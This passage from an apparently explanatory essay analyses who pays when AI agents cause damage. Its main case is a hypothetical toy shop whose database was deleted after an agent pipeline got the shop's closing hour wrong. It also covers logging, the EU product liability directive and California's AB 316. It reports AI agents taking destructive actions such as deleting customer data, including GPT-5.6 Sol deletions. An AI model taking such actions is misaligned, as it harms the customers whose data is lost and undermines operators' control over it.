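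If three vendors had supplied the models involved in the toy shop's six o'clock mistake, the two whose models planned and ordered the upgrade could say that their models followed the record they received. The third, whose model wrote the wrong hour, could say that the operator should have compared the record with the shop's message.

An investigator could rerun the job on a copy, correcting one step at a time. The upgrade would have waited until evening if the first model had written the right hour, a program had checked the record, or the orchestrator had passed on the customer's own sentence. Any of these changes could have prevented the loss, but someone would still have to decide who had a duty to make them. The models may also answer differently when the job is rerun.

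Barrak's method of blaming the earliest unrepaired error requires a record of every step's output and the correct output to compare it with. The shop's message gives the correct closing time, but nobody has a list of the correct outputs for every command in a server repair.

Reid and colleagues treat an operator and its model vendor as joint deployers of a single agent. They think the arrangement changes when another organisation's agent joins, because no single organisation then controls the whole system. A hosting company could easily end up in this situation without knowing it. If the toy shop's owner has a personal agent write to the company, a misunderstanding may begin on a machine whose logs the company can't see.

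### Records that would settle a dispute

Reid's group recommends logging the whole chain, with a separate identity and a named responsible person for each running agent. If a log gives only the type of agent, a reader can't tell two copies apart. The following records would be enough to answer most of the likely questions about the toy shop's job.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Time and order of every model call | Where did the wrong hour first appear? |
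| Exact version of each model | Had the vendor changed the model since the operator tested it? |
| Full input to each call | Did the orchestrator leave out the closing time? |
| Full output of each call | Did the model ask for this action, or did a program alter the request? |
| Command as it ran, and the reply | What changed on the server, and when? |
| Credential used, and its owner | Who had given the agent this access? |
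| Any approval, and what the approver saw | Did a person accept the action with the facts in view? |

The full inputs to the model are the easiest records to neglect because they are long and may contain customers' names and addresses. Without them, an operator can't show whether the model failed to follow an instruction or never received it, which is often the main dispute between operator and vendor.

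The operator usually keeps this log, and some entries may show that the operator was at fault. The shop would be safer with its own copy, sent automatically at the end of each job.

Reid and colleagues also recommend assigning responsibility in advance to whoever owns a system or approves its actions. The operator could then compensate the shop without first finding the step that caused the damage.

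### European product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the maker of a defective product to pay for certain kinds of damage even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from 9 December.

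Under the directive, software counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. However, the directive protects only individuals, not companies, and does not cover most of the losses in this kind of work.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Family photos on a private server | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
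| The same photos, if a free backup exists | Usually not, because there may be no financial loss |
| A toy shop's order database | No, because the shop uses the data professionally |
| A freelancer's file with both family and business records | No, because any professional use excludes the data |
| Sales lost while a website is down | No, because a purely financial loss isn't enough |

The toy shop would therefore get nothing for its database under the directive, even if its owner trades as an individual. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also lost business data. The directive is unlikely to cover a false sentence on a web page either, because the European Union doesn't treat information as a product.

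A person who lost family photos would be in a much stronger position. The hosting company would probably count as the manufacturer of the pipeline, and the model vendor as the manufacturer of a component. If both were liable, the person could claim the full amount from either. The hosting company might argue that it sells a service, which the directive doesn't cover as such. But the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a court might well reject that argument.

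Neither company could rely on its contract to avoid paying the injured person. A warning that the model makes mistakes wouldn't be enough either, since warnings can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The vendor would have one important defence if the defect came from the design of the hosting company's pipeline, such as a token that let the agent delete any customer's data.

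The ban on contractual limits protects the injured person but not the hosting company. If the hosting company compensated that person and then tried to recover the money from the vendor, national law would govern the claim, and the limit in the vendor's contract might still apply. The directive explicitly allows a manufacturer to agree to give up such a claim against a small company that supplied the software.

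The directive also helps claimants who can't see inside a pipeline. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. The duty covers only evidence that the company has, which could benefit an operator that keeps poor logs. But a court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technical complexity makes full proof too difficult.

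Data-protection law may give people other claims. The directive's limits on business data don't remove rights under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A shop's order database typically contains personal data about its customers. Hostinger says it processes such data on its own customer's behalf when it provides hosting, virtual private servers and the AI Builder. Its AI Builder terms make that customer solely responsible for having a legal basis to process any personal data in the inputs and outputs.

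### California and the claim that the AI acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. An operator therefore couldn't use the defence that nobody ordered the deletion and the agent did it by itself. The rule has no exception for harm to businesses, so it could help the toy shop where the European directive doesn't, if California law applied to the shop's claim.

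The rule has limited effect because it doesn't create a new right to compensation. The shop would still need grounds for its claim, such as carelessness by the hosting company. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was more at fault. For example, a vendor could say that the operator gave the agent excessive permissions, much as Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for the Cost Explorer interruption.

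### Whether the operator or the vendor should pay

The case for making the operator pay is that the operator controls how much damage a bad output can do. It sets the agent's access permissions, approval gates and backups, and it knows whether a command will run on a staging copy or a live shop. The vendor receives only a request for text and may not know that its answer can delete a database. If the vendor had to pay for every such loss, operators would have less reason to spend money on restricting the agent's access, and careful operators would pay higher prices to cover losses caused by careless ones.

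But the vendor built the model and knows more about its faults than an operator can learn from a few hundred test requests. OpenAI had seen behaviour related to the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions in its own tests before it released the model. An operator can't retrain a vendor's model and may not notice when the vendor changes it, whereas the vendor can correct a fault once for thousands of operators. If contracts protect the vendor from nearly all the losses, it has less financial reason to correct faults, although it may still lose customers.

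Making the operator pay the customer first seems the better rule. The customer has a contract with the operator and can't be expected to investigate several model vendors, while the operator has the logs and could have limited the damage. However, a small operator could go bankrupt if one fault hits many customers at once.

The vendor should still bear part of the loss when its conduct made the damage more likely, for example if it knew the model tended to do something dangerous and didn't warn operators, or if it changed a model without notice. Under Anthropic's current terms, the operator would recover at most a year's fees, and nothing for lost data or profits. A large operator may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small hosting company probably has to accept the standard terms. It should therefore set its agents' permissions assuming it will pay for their mistakes.
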